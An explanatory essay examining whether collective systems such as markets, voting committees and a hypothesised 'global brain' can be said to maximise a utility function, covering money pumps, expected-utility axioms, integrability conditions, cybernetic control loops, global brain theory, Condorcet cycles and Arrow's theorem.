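# Whether a global brain or other collective system can be said to maximise a utility function

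## What it means for a system to maximise a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the system it describes chooses outcomes with higher numbers over those with lower ones. The idea comes from economics. William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras brought it into the theory of the consumer in the late nineteenth century. Hosoya (2024) recounts in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* that earlier economists did not use it. They assumed only that a buyer has a sense of what one good is worth in terms of another, and keeps trading until that ratio matches the ratio of market prices.

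Most of the theory still concerns a single chooser, such as a shopper or a gambler, but economists also write about what a market maximises, and biologists about what an ant colony maximises. Some theorists describe all people, their computers and the links between them as a "global brain" with its own goals. The mathematics does not require a mind or a single body, so we can ask whether a crowd's choices maximise a utility function, just as we can for a shopper's.

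### Preferences and money pumps

A system prefers A to B if it picks A when it can have either. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or counts them as equally good. They are transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. For a finite list of outcomes, these two conditions are enough for a utility function to exist. One such function scores each outcome by the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as. For a continuous range of outcomes, the ranking must also have no sudden jumps. Only the order of the scores matters at this stage, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same choices as 100, 7 and −4.

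A person who violates the transitivity condition can lose money through trades she willingly accepts. Suppose she prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each time by enough to pay one cent for the swap. She starts with an apple. A dealer gives her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. She has an apple again but three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function fits her choices, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

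Foresight defeats this simple version, as Gustafsson (2022) agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments*. If she knows all three offers in advance, she will take the cherry and refuse the rest, because going on would leave her with a poorer apple and she prefers the cherry. But he also describes a sequence that works on people who plan ahead. The dealer announces all his offers at the start. She can first pay one cent to keep her apple and end the dealing. If she declines, he will offer her a banana for the apple and stop if she takes it. If she declines that too, he will offer a cherry for the apple. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the cherry in the last round, so the middle round is a choice between the banana and the cherry, and she would take the banana. The first round is therefore a choice between a banana and an apple less one cent, and she pays the cent, even though she could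 have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The argument for completeness is weaker. Someone with no preference between an apple and an orange may be indifferent, so that adding a cent to either would make her prefer it. Or she may have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, which an extra cent would not close. A person with a gap might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for an apple less one cent, but nothing compels her to make either swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* does contain a sequence of offers that compels the loss, but it depends on a rule of caution about options that might turn out worse, and on the assumption that only the options still available should guide a choice. A person who turns down the apple less one cent because she could once have had an apple for free violates that assumption and avoids the loss. This weakness in the argument matters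 for groups because their preferences are often incomplete.

### Choices under uncertainty

A ranking of sure outcomes does not determine a ranking of gambles. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that covers gambles. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and imposed four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, requires that if L is worse than M and M is worse than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The fourth, independence, requires that a preference for L over M remain when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery N.

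A system whose preferences meet the four axioms acts as if it gave each outcome a utility u and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … over the lottery's outcomes. Conversely, anything that maximises expected utility obeys the axioms. The proof constructs u on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the system is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, if the best outcome is an apple, the worst is a cherry, and the system is indifferent between a sure banana and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the apple, the banana has a utility of 0.7.

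The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so one can multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but one can't change them in any other way. The relative sizes of the differences between utilities therefore carry information, unlike in a plain ranking. But the theorem gives no way to compare one member's scale with another's, so adding up the utilities of a group's members requires a rule of comparison from outside the theorem.

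Independence, the most demanding axiom, requires that the value of a prize in one branch of a lottery not depend on what the other branches contain. Gustafsson gives an example of preferences that violate it, which many readers will share. You prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because you would hate to end up with nothing. You also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since you may end up with nothing either way. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $3 million is 1, your first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be above one half and your second requires it to be below one half, so no value fits both. The French economist Maurice Allais used similar lotteries in the best-known challenge to the axiom. Gustafsson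 argues that a money pump can exploit people with such preferences too, though for continuity he claims only something close to a money-pump argument.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. When they are not given, a coherent system must also act on a single set of probabilities. The usual argument for this is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs, not preferences. A group that has agreed on its probabilities may therefore still have no utility function.

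### Small trades and closed loops

Large systems such as markets and ant colonies usually change in small steps rather than choosing from a set of options. For small steps, the absence of cycles takes a more geometrical form.

Suppose a system holds an amount x of one good and y of another, and values any small trade in cents. Two numbers then describe its preferences at each holding, the value per unit of a little more of the first good and of a little more of the second. We call this pair the preference field. If the field is (y, x), a trade that changes the holdings by dx and dy is worth y dx + x dy. This is the change in the product xy, so the field is the gradient of xy, and xy is a utility function for the system. If the field is (−y, x), the same trade is worth −y dx + x dy. Now suppose small trades take each system's holdings anticlockwise round a square with sides of length 1, and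 we add up the value of every trade.

| Side of the square | Value under (y, x) | Value under (−y, x) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 2 |

The system with the field (−y, x) gains 2 by its own valuation on each lap, although its holdings end up where they started. A dealer could charge it almost two cents per lap and then repeat the trades, so this is a money pump in small steps. No utility function fits the system, because a function of the holdings must return to its original value when the holdings do.

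Suda (2007) sets out the general theorem behind this example in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*. Three conditions are equivalent: the field is the gradient of some function; adding up the field between two holdings gives the same total along every path; and the rate at which the worth of good i changes with the amount of good j equals the rate at which the worth of j changes with the amount of i. The field (y, x) meets these conditions because both rates are 1, but (−y, x) does not because its rates are −1 and 1.

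The amounts in cents are essential here. If we know only which small trades the system welcomes, and not how much it would pay for them, then with two goods we can always find a function that fits, at least near any given holding. Even (−y, x) has one, since the ratio y/x rises with every trade the system welcomes as long as both amounts are above zero. Pareto imposed the path condition on two goods in 1892, and later economists, including George Stigler, took this for a mistake. Suda argues that Pareto was working at that point with measurable amounts of utility, for which the condition is needed, and that elsewhere he correctly stated that two goods need no condition if only the ordering matters. In the square above, money acts as a third good, so the ratio y/x does not protect the system from the dealer.

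With three or more goods, a buyer's field of preference directions may not match any utility function. In 1946 the mathematician Jean Ville proposed the test that no closed path should exist on which every small step is an improvement. *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* (Hurwicz and Richter, 1979) showed that this is equivalent to the symmetry conditions economists use to reconstruct a utility function from spending data. Hosoya proves that a smooth enough field passes Ville's test if and only if there is a utility function whose level surfaces lie at right angles to the field. With two goods, every field passes. With three or more, every region of possible fields contains a smaller region in which none pass. Hosoya uses Paul Samuelson's phrase "easily cheated" for a buyer who fails, because the buyer will accept a few swaps that together leave them with less of everything.

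That thinness puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a collective dealing in many goods has a utility function, though I would not read it as a probability, since nobody draws real buyers or markets at random from the space of fields. Such a collective will not have a utility function by default, so the claim needs a reason, such as a mechanism that removes the loops. Passing the loop test also does not show that the system picks its best option. A buyer who prefers all of one good or all of the other to a mixture may have a utility function, yet prices may match the buyer's private exchange ratios at the worst point the budget allows. Hurwicz and Richter found that the absence of loops does not guarantee that a buyer passes even the weakest standard test of consistent buying.

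### When the claim is empty

According to a well-known argument, saying that a system maximises a utility function places no constraint on its behaviour. Any system, even a falling stone, perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to its actual history from beginning to end and 0 to every other possible history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point, citing the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function that ranks it above the alternatives. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, and whose utility function rewards whatever twitch comes next.

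Both can be right, because the fruit-swapper failed only on the assumption that "an apple" meant the same thing at the start and at the end. If an apple after three swaps is a different outcome from an apple before them, her preferences no longer form a cycle. Gustafsson considers this defence, using the example of someone who distinguishes a poorer apple from a poorer apple that she could have had for free. He replies that if such distinctions were unlimited, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them.

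That remedy works tolerably for a person, because we have some idea of what a person can reasonably care about. It helps much less with an ant colony or a climate, where nobody can say which differences ought to matter. A simpler rule seems better for collectives. Anyone who claims that a collective maximises a utility function must fix the list of outcomes before looking at its behaviour, and must describe them in terms that do not mention that behaviour, such as quantities of goods or travel times. They must then predict choices that the system has not yet made.

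Under that rule, the claim makes predictions that can be counted. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs. If an observer has watched a system choose between the nine pairs of neighbours in a ranking, completeness and transitivity predict the other 36 choices, and a single clear reversal counts against the claim. A function that assigns 1 to whatever happened predicts none of them, because it is fitted after each choice. Some correct predictions will still be easy to make, and formal measures of goal-directedness try to quantify how easy.

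### Three different claims

Even when the outcomes are fixed, the claim that a collective maximises something can mean any of three things. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *choice claim* is that the collective's choices fit a utility function. Everything above about fruit, lotteries and loops bears on this claim. Testing it requires knowing what the collective would choose from different options, including ones it has not yet faced. The claim is about the pattern of choices, whatever mechanism produces them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that anyone consults the function or knows it exists.

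The *dynamics claim* is that some function rises as the collective changes over time. A marble in a bowl makes no choices, but it loses energy to friction and settles at the bottom, so the negative of its energy rises until it comes to rest. Even where there are choices, a process that climbs by small steps can stop at a low peak. If a function has one peak of height 3 and another of height 10, such a process stops at 3 if it starts near the lower peak, whereas a system whose choices fit the function would take the 10 when offered both. Hosoya connects the two claims for a single buyer who can sense only the local direction of improvement. Such a buyer is sure to settle at a stopping point, whatever method of improvement they use, if and only if their behaviour also fits a utility function. That result covers one buyer with one preference field, while a collective has many members, each with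 their own field.

The *design claim* is that someone built or arranged the collective to raise a function chosen beforehand. This is a claim about history, and records can settle it even if the design fails. A firm may pay its sales staff by commission to raise profits and then find that they sell contracts that lose money. The designer's function, profit, is then a poor guide to what the sales staff do.

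Selection can produce the same gap without a designer. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum essay that its author labels low-confidence speculation, contrasts a system that maximises one fixed function in every situation with a system that runs habits selected because they did well on a function in the past. Evolution favoured mammals that left more descendants, yet mammals value play, friendship and safety for their own sake. The essay takes this as evidence that selecting for a function does not produce a system that maximises it. One commenter replied that such agents will still tend to resolve conflicts among their habits, at least over the things they care about most, without adopting one function for everything. If so, the choice claim can hold over a limited range of options and fail outside it, and anyone who makes the claim about a collective should specify the range.

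## What global brain theorists say about the network's goals

Human society as a whole is the largest collective to which anyone has attributed goals. In the late nineteenth century the British philosopher Herbert Spencer based his *Principles of Sociology* on the premise that society is an organism whose parts become more interdependent as it grows. He argued that it has no mind of its own, because consciousness is spread across all its members rather than concentrated in one small part, as it is in an animal. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the idea from Spencer to the World Wide Web. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin foresaw a worldwide layer of thought, the "noosphere", in which people would unite in a kind of super-consciousness. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone, which he hoped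 would give humanity a common purpose. The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in a book that Heylighen dates to 1982 and others date to 1983.

Most of the theory about the network's goals comes from a group around the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, who predicted in 1977 that people would link their nervous systems and form a single superbeing. Turchin founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn in 1989, and Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel joined a year later. In 1996 Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel set up a Global Brain Group. According to CLEA, Heylighen's research centre, a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation later made it possible to create a Global Brain Institute.

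Marxists object that comparing society to an organism hides conflict and defends the existing order, while free-market advocates object that it reduces people to cells. Evolutionary biologists ask what would stop free riders, who live off the efforts of others. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell answered that communities press their members to conform, and that a cheat usually stands alone against a majority. Even so, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* likens humanity to a slime mould or a sponge, whose cells can also live alone, rather than to a true multicellular animal.

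### The market as a control loop

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, asks how useful it is to model society as an organism, leaving aside whether it strictly is one. He uses William Powers's theory of control in living things to explain how society could have goals without a central controller. In that theory, an organism compares what it perceives with a preferred level, called the reference level, and acts to reduce the difference, then perceives the result and acts again. For example, people sweat when they are too hot and shiver when they are too cold, which keeps their body temperature near 36.5°C.

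Powers found that a good control loop makes large corrections for small deviations. Suppose a draught would cool a room to 10 degrees below its target temperature, and a heater adds g degrees of warmth for every degree the room remains below the target. The remaining gap e satisfies e = 10 − ge, so e = 10/(1 + g). The room ends up 5 degrees too cold if g = 1, but only 1 degree too cold if g = 9.

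Heylighen finds the same loop in a market. Demand for a commodity such as bread is the reference level. A poor harvest pushes supply below it. The shortage raises the price, which measures the gap between supply and demand, and the higher price leads bakers to bake more. Supply recovers and the price comes back down. A glut sets off the same steps in reverse. Nobody controls the process, because demand emerges from the desires of all consumers and supply from the actions of all producers.

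The loop is real, but buyers also respond to prices, and that changes what it regulates. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 140 − 4p loaves a day and bakers supply 40 + 6p. At a price of 10, both numbers are 100. A bad harvest then cuts supply by 20 loaves at every price. The market settles at a price of 12, where buyers want and bakers supply 92 loaves. Bakers replaced only 12 of the 20 missing loaves, and buyers gave up the other 8. A thermostat that worked this way would respond to a cold spell partly by heating the room and partly by lowering its own setting.

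Demand also depends on who has the money. Suppose Ann spends everything on bread, Bob spends everything on wine, and a loaf and a bottle cost one coin each. If Ann has 80 coins and Bob has 20, the reference levels are 80 loaves and 20 bottles. If Ann has 20 coins and Bob has 80, the levels are 20 loaves and 80 bottles, even though their tastes are the same.

### Whose goals the network serves

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* compares the whole network to a market. It says the global brain is not autonomous and would cease to exist if people stopped using it. Because the global brain emerges from the knowledge, actions and preferences of all people, the FAQ argues, its goals are humanity's goals. Similarly, it says a market's overall goal is to satisfy demand, which "is simply a word for what the public collectively desires". As the example of Ann and Bob shows, that is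 true only if we weight each desire by the money behind it.

The FAQ also concedes that markets produce booms and busts, inequality and pollution, and recommends regulation, taxes and subsidies to control these side effects. But if satisfying demand were the whole goal, pollution would be a failure only to the extent that people would pay to avoid it, so regulating it beyond that point implies some other standard. For the network, the FAQ leaves the choice of standard to a supranational body that represents all users, such as the World Wide Web Consortium.

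Theorists also say the network will serve minority tastes as well as the majority's. If you like early jazz and I like baroque music, it will find more jazz for you and more baroque music for me, so its values will be more complex than any one person's. For music, it makes no practical difference whether the network has one utility function or many, because copying a recording for you takes nothing from me. If we score the outcome as a times your satisfaction plus b times mine, every positive a and b favours serving us both. An observer could never work out a and b from such choices, and could just as well describe the network as serving two separate functions.

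The weights start to matter when something is scarce, even if only space on a web page. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed a web that learns from its users. When someone visits two pages in quick succession, the link between them gains weight, and each page displays only the links above a minimum weight. If 500 people follow one link and three follow another, the second may disappear, however much the three valued it. The design applies the same rule to all users, but the rule counts visits without measuring how much each one mattered. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web describes two safeguards. Links made by a page's author stay in place, and each page adapts to its own readers because different communities visit different pages.

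People cannot each have their own limit on carbon dioxide, which the FAQ gives as an example of a rule that the global community might adopt for everyone. A single limit has to cover both people who want a strict one and people who want none, just as a committee has to make one decision for members who disagree. The network in the FAQ therefore has billions of utility functions, one for each person whose preferences are coherent enough, and several procedures for settling conflicts among them. Prices weight people's preferences by money, link counts by clicks and elections by votes, and nothing in the model ensures that these procedures produce a single ranking.

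### Set points and maximisation

A system can have a goal without maximising anything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* starts with a fixed state, like the one a thermostat maintains, and extends the idea to a moving target, such as a plane that a missile is chasing, and to an acceptable range, such as a body temperature between 35 and 40 degrees. Control becomes maximisation only in the most general case, where the goal is a "fitness" function that ranks every state.

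For a single variable, the difference is mostly one of notation. A thermostat set to 20 degrees maximises −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature. The function is −4 at 18 degrees and −1 at 21, so it ranks 21 above 18. But the thermostat never has to choose between those two temperatures. It only pushes the room towards 20, and any function with its only peak at 20 would fit that behaviour equally well. The squared deviation therefore describes the thermostat but predicts nothing beyond its setting.

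With two set points, we may have to decide how far to move from one to get closer to the other. Suppose we want a room at 20 degrees with 50 per cent humidity, and we score it by −(T − 20)² − w(H − 50)², where T is the temperature, H is the humidity and w is a weight. The room is at 20 degrees and 60 per cent. Opening a window would bring it to 17 degrees and 50 per cent. The score is −100w with the window shut and −9 with it open, so we should open it if w is greater than 0.09. A thermostat and a separate dehumidifier contain no w, so their set points don't determine whether to open the window. Society has many variables to keep within limits. Prices give exchange rates between those that people trade, but many of the others have no price.

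Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that nobody could specify a complete utility function for the real world. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he holds that achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits. Even a shopper with 24 criteria cannot score elegance or safety exactly, does not know how much each criterion should count, and cannot be sure that the scores can be added together. Twenty-four yes-or-no criteria already allow almost 17 million combinations, and in an open environment there are more possible outcomes than any physically possible computer could process.

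This is a good argument against trying to write down humanity's utility function and build a network to maximise it. It is a weaker argument against the claim that a system's choices fit some utility function, because that can be true even if nobody writes the function down or computes it. Still, a system that cannot survey its options needs some other mechanism to keep its choices consistent, and Heylighen's argument makes it harder to assume that such a mechanism exists.

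The set points also change, but this need not be a problem. In Powers's theory, goals form a hierarchy in which a higher goal and the perceived situation together determine the lower goals. For example, a householder may set the thermostat to 20 degrees by day and 16 at night. These preferences reverse every twelve hours if we list only temperatures as outcomes, but one utility function fits them all if we list temperature and time of day together. We can write that function down in advance because the thermostat does not affect the clock.

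Demand is different because the market itself helps to change it. Trade makes some people richer and others poorer, which changes what the market treats as demand. The market steers towards bread if earlier trades left Ann with the 80 coins, and towards wine if they left Bob with them, even when the bakeries and vineyards are the same. This is path dependence, unless these changes in wealth happen to make no difference to total demand.

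More recently, *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", a condition to which a system returns after a disturbance but from which it would drift without continual effort. This fits an animal's body temperature well, and it could fit a market that returns to a steady supply of bread. However, the definition describes a system's dynamics, which may not match its preferences. A society with two such attractors, one rich and unequal and the other poorer and more equal, might return to whichever it was in even if it would choose the other.

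### Survival, fitness and growth

A fixed goal at the top of the hierarchy could still explain the changing goals below it, as a householder's wish for comfort explains both settings of the thermostat. The Principia Cybernetica group proposes survival as this top goal. When reproduction is included, the goal becomes fitness, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values* defines as maximising the probability that our genes or memes (units of culture) will still exist in future generations. The group derives the goal of growth from fitness, arguing that whoever stops innovating eventually loses to competitors who continue. Since a probability is a number, fitness looks more like a utility function than anything else the theorists propose.

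Fitness does rank some options. If opioid drugs could make everyone perfectly happy now, but only until an unsustainable supply ran out, fitness would rank that world below a less happy one that endured. Other cases are harder, such as choosing between a population of 10 billion with an 80 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and one of 1 billion with a 95 per cent chance. The smaller population is more likely to survive, but the larger has more expected survivors, 8 billion against 0.95 billion. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ethics* discusses a similar trade-off between animals that breed fast, like mice, and animals that live long, like elephants, and recommends that a crowded society favour long life. It also describes reconciling the survival of the individual, the society and the planet as the main unsolved problem, since what is best for a part is in general not best for the whole.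 A utility function for the whole would have to include a solution to this problem.

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Will for immortality*, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen accept that fitness is defined by survival, in reply to the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. But by that definition every system that has survived was fit, whatever it did, so the claim that it maximised fitness is as empty as a utility function fitted after the event. To give the claim content, someone would have to estimate the chances of survival under two policies beforehand and predict which one society will adopt.

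Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, expects the prediction to succeed because fitness is the implicit goal of every system that natural selection has created. This is plausible for mice, though even there selection works through substitutes. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, without estimating the risk of poison. The reasoning has a gap when applied to humanity as a whole, because selection requires a population of rivals and there is only one global society. Heylighen can reply with Ashby's result that any system whose changes are not fully reversible will leave unstable states and end up in stable ones, which he also counts as selection. But a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl meets the same criterion, so meeting it does not show that society chooses what will help it survive.

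A global brain may yet face rivals. In 2007 Heylighen expected global communication to bring agreement on basic values. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that the opposite has happened and that separate, competing superorganisms have become more likely. Competition could select for the fitness of each superorganism, partly at the expense of the others, but together they would still have no common goal.

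Turchin believed that each person freely chooses their supreme goal and that evolution cannot supply it. In *Science and human values*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, he argues that goals follow logically only from other goals, and repeats a philosopher's remark that nobody can learn from a railway timetable where they want to go. He thought that the world's ethical and religious teachings share a will to immortality, but he recommended it as a goal for individuals, who may each decline it. His recommendation therefore does not describe what their network maximises.

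Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1989) asks people to protect humanity and the natural world, and to leave as much room as possible for further integration and evolution. It describes a contradiction between integrating people and leaving them free, and warns that evolution would reach a dead end without integration, or if integration crushed freedom. This warning rules out the extremes but doesn't determine how to weigh integration against freedom between them. Suppose we could measure integration I and freedom F, and one society had I = 8 and F = 2 while another had I = 3 and F = 5. The first society scores higher on the function I × F (16 against 15), but the second scores higher on I × F² (75 against 32). Both functions fit the manifesto's warning, since each is zero when either quantity is zero.

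In *Collective Utility*, Heylighen (1997) uses the title phrase to mean the usefulness of ideas that help a group but would be useless to someone living alone, such as languages, technical standards and traffic rules. Groups with such ideas do better, so the ideas persist. This explains why a country has some rule about which side of the road to drive on, and it ranks having a rule above having none. But the concept is further from a utility function than its name suggests. It gives no reason to prefer driving on the left to driving on the right, and no way to compare a good traffic code with a good moral code if a group can teach only one.

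Goertzel has proposed joy, growth and choice as basic values. All three count in favour of a cure for a painful disease. Compulsory schooling until the age of 18 may add to growth but takes away choice, and mass sedation might add to joy but reduce growth and choice. If we rank one option above another only when it does at least as well on every value, many pairs of options remain unranked and preferences are incomplete. As with the apple and the orange, these gaps need not cost anyone money, but no utility function can represent incomplete preferences. Assigning weights to joy, growth and choice would close the gaps, but the ranking would then depend largely on the weights chosen.

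Schmalzried (2025), in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity*, summarises the writer Nate Hagens's view that humanity is a superorganism with an insatiable appetite for growth and resources, whose results go beyond what any individual intends. This view is easier to check than the other proposals because energy use and economic output can be measured. But growth in these measures is evidence only of how the system changes over time. Showing that humanity maximises resource use would require predicting that societies choose whichever of two available policies uses more resources, and every tax that cuts fuel use is evidence against that.

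### Goals that change

All these proposals assume that an intelligent network needs a goal for its intelligence to serve. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas disagree in *Open-Ended Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence need not serve goals given in advance and is better understood as the process in which agents and their goals take shape. Schmalzried draws on a similar idea from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied how individuals form in relation to their surroundings instead of treating them as finished things. If this is right, it is too early to ask what the global brain maximises, because its goals are still forming. However, if goals may change in any direction, no behaviour could count against the view, and it yields no predictions until someone specifies which changes to expect.

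In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2026) argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global brain networks that evolve goals and behave like agents. She treats controlling these networks as a problem, which contradicts the assurance in Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ that humans will always remain in control.

The FAQ's own account of how the network spreads weakens that assurance. People who join gain such an advantage that others have to imitate them or fall behind, so anyone who leaves on their own loses a lot, even if everyone would be better off leaving together. People could then be stuck with a network that most of them dislike. But that would not show that the network has goals of its own, since a financial crash is also beyond everyone's control and nobody thinks the market was trying to cause it.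 Schneider's claim needs different evidence, such as a network that reaches the same result by new routes when people block the old ones, and gives up other things to do so.

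## A committee that votes

Elections are one way to settle conflicts between the users of a global brain, but even three voters can produce group preferences that form a cycle. A committee is choosing between three sites, A, B and C, for a new library. Mary ranks them A, B, C. Nils ranks them B, C, A, and Omar ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B (Mary and Omar), B to C (Mary and Nils) and C to A (Nils and Omar). The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. No utility function can represent the committee's preferences, even though each member has a utility function.

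The cycle can cost the committee money. Suppose the current plan is A, and each member would pay up to 10 coins to move one place up their own ranking. The person who sets the agenda charges each member one coin for every change the committee adopts. He first proposes replacing A with C, and Nils and Omar vote for it. Mary and Nils then vote to replace C with B, and Mary and Omar vote to replace B with A. The plan is A again, and each member is three coins poorer. Every member would have refused the three changes if he had offered them as a package. A committee that foresees the later proposals will stop partway through the cycle, but its majority preferences have the same pattern as the fruit-swapper's, so the money pump that works on people who plan ahead also works on the committee.

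Even without fees, the agenda-setter can choose the winning site by holding it back for the final vote. If the committee votes on two sites and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. This is path dependence, since the result depends on the order of the votes even though the members' preferences stay the same.

Three people can rank three sites without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur one time in 18. A committee could therefore vote for years without a cycle, and its votes would fit a utility function during that time, but majority voting does not guarantee that cycles will never occur.

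### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student in economics, asked whether any other voting rule could give that guarantee. He considered rules that take the members' rankings and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings that the members might have, including rankings with ties.
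- *Social ordering*: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- *Unanimity*: if every member strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x strictly above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each member ranks x and y, whatever they think of other options.
- *No dictator*: there is no member whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the other members prefer.

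Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of members. For a finite list of options, the social ordering condition requires the group always to have a utility function.

The proof uses decisive sets. A set of members is decisive if they get their way on any pair of options whenever they agree on that pair. By unanimity, the whole committee is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating this step leaves a single decisive member.

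Suppose Mary and Nils are decisive together, and the members have their original rankings of the library sites. Mary and Nils both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it has sided with Mary against both others. If it does not, C is at least as high as A. Since B is above C, B is also above A, and the group has sided with Nils against both others. Either way, one person has prevailed alone on some pair. By independence, that person will prevail on that pair whenever the members divide over it in the same way.

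If Mary wins in this way on one pair, she wins on every pair. Suppose she got A ranked above C against the wishes of Nils and Omar. Now let her rank the sites A, C, B, while Nils and Omar both put C first and rank A and B in either order. The group ranks A above C, because the members divide over that pair as before, and C above B, because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above B, whichever of the two Nils and Omar prefer. The same argument with the letters changed covers the other pairs, so Mary is a dictator. In a larger committee, one part of the decisive set takes Mary's role, the rest of the set takes Nils's, and everyone outside it takes Omar's.

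The theorem rules out any general method that builds a collective utility function from rankings alone, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator. Particular committees can still have utility functions. If Nils came to share Mary's ranking, for example, majority voting would return A, B, C. A group's ranking can also match one member's without that member being in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member always adopts the opinions of whoever sits closest. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator on the restricted set of rankings that can arise.

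The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had applied to groups a standard that belongs to individuals. Arrow replied that a transitive ranking keeps a group's choice from depending on the path taken to reach it, which is a good reason to want one even if groups have no minds.

### Ways round the theorem

Majority voting avoids cycles if the members' preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose the committee is choosing a budget of 10, 20 or 30 million. Mary wants to spend as little as possible and Omar as much as possible. Nils prefers 20, then 30, then 10. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. A majority prefers 20 to both other budgets, and 30 to 10, so there is no cycle.

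Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a transitive ranking when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the median voter's favourite, and here the median voter is Nils. His preferred budget beats any larger one because everyone who wants to spend less than he does votes with him, and the same reasoning applies to smaller budgets. The three library sites cannot be placed on such a line, because the middle one would never be anyone's last choice, and each site is somebody's last choice.

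Black's condition is plausible when a committee decides on a single quantity, such as a budget or a limit on carbon dioxide, but less so when it must decide on a budget and a site together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, but a theorist who relies on this has to show that it happened in the group being studied.

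Another option is to give up independence. Under Jean-Charles de Borda's method, each member gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. The points always rank the options on the list, so they are a utility function for it. All three library sites get six points. But if someone else buys site C and the committee counts again with two points for a first place and one for a second, A beats B by five points to four, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The committee therefore has a utility function for each list of options, but these functions can rank the same two options differently. Members can also help their favourite by lying and ranking its strongest rival last, an objection to which Borda is said to have replied that he intended his scheme for honest people.

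Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow did this deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework to include utilities, and found that this avoids the impossibility only if we can compare utilities between people. The table shows why. Multiplying all of Omar's numbers by three does not change his preferences, even between gambles, but it changes which site has the highest total.

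| Site | Mary | Nils | Omar | Total | Total with Omar's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 28 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 32 |

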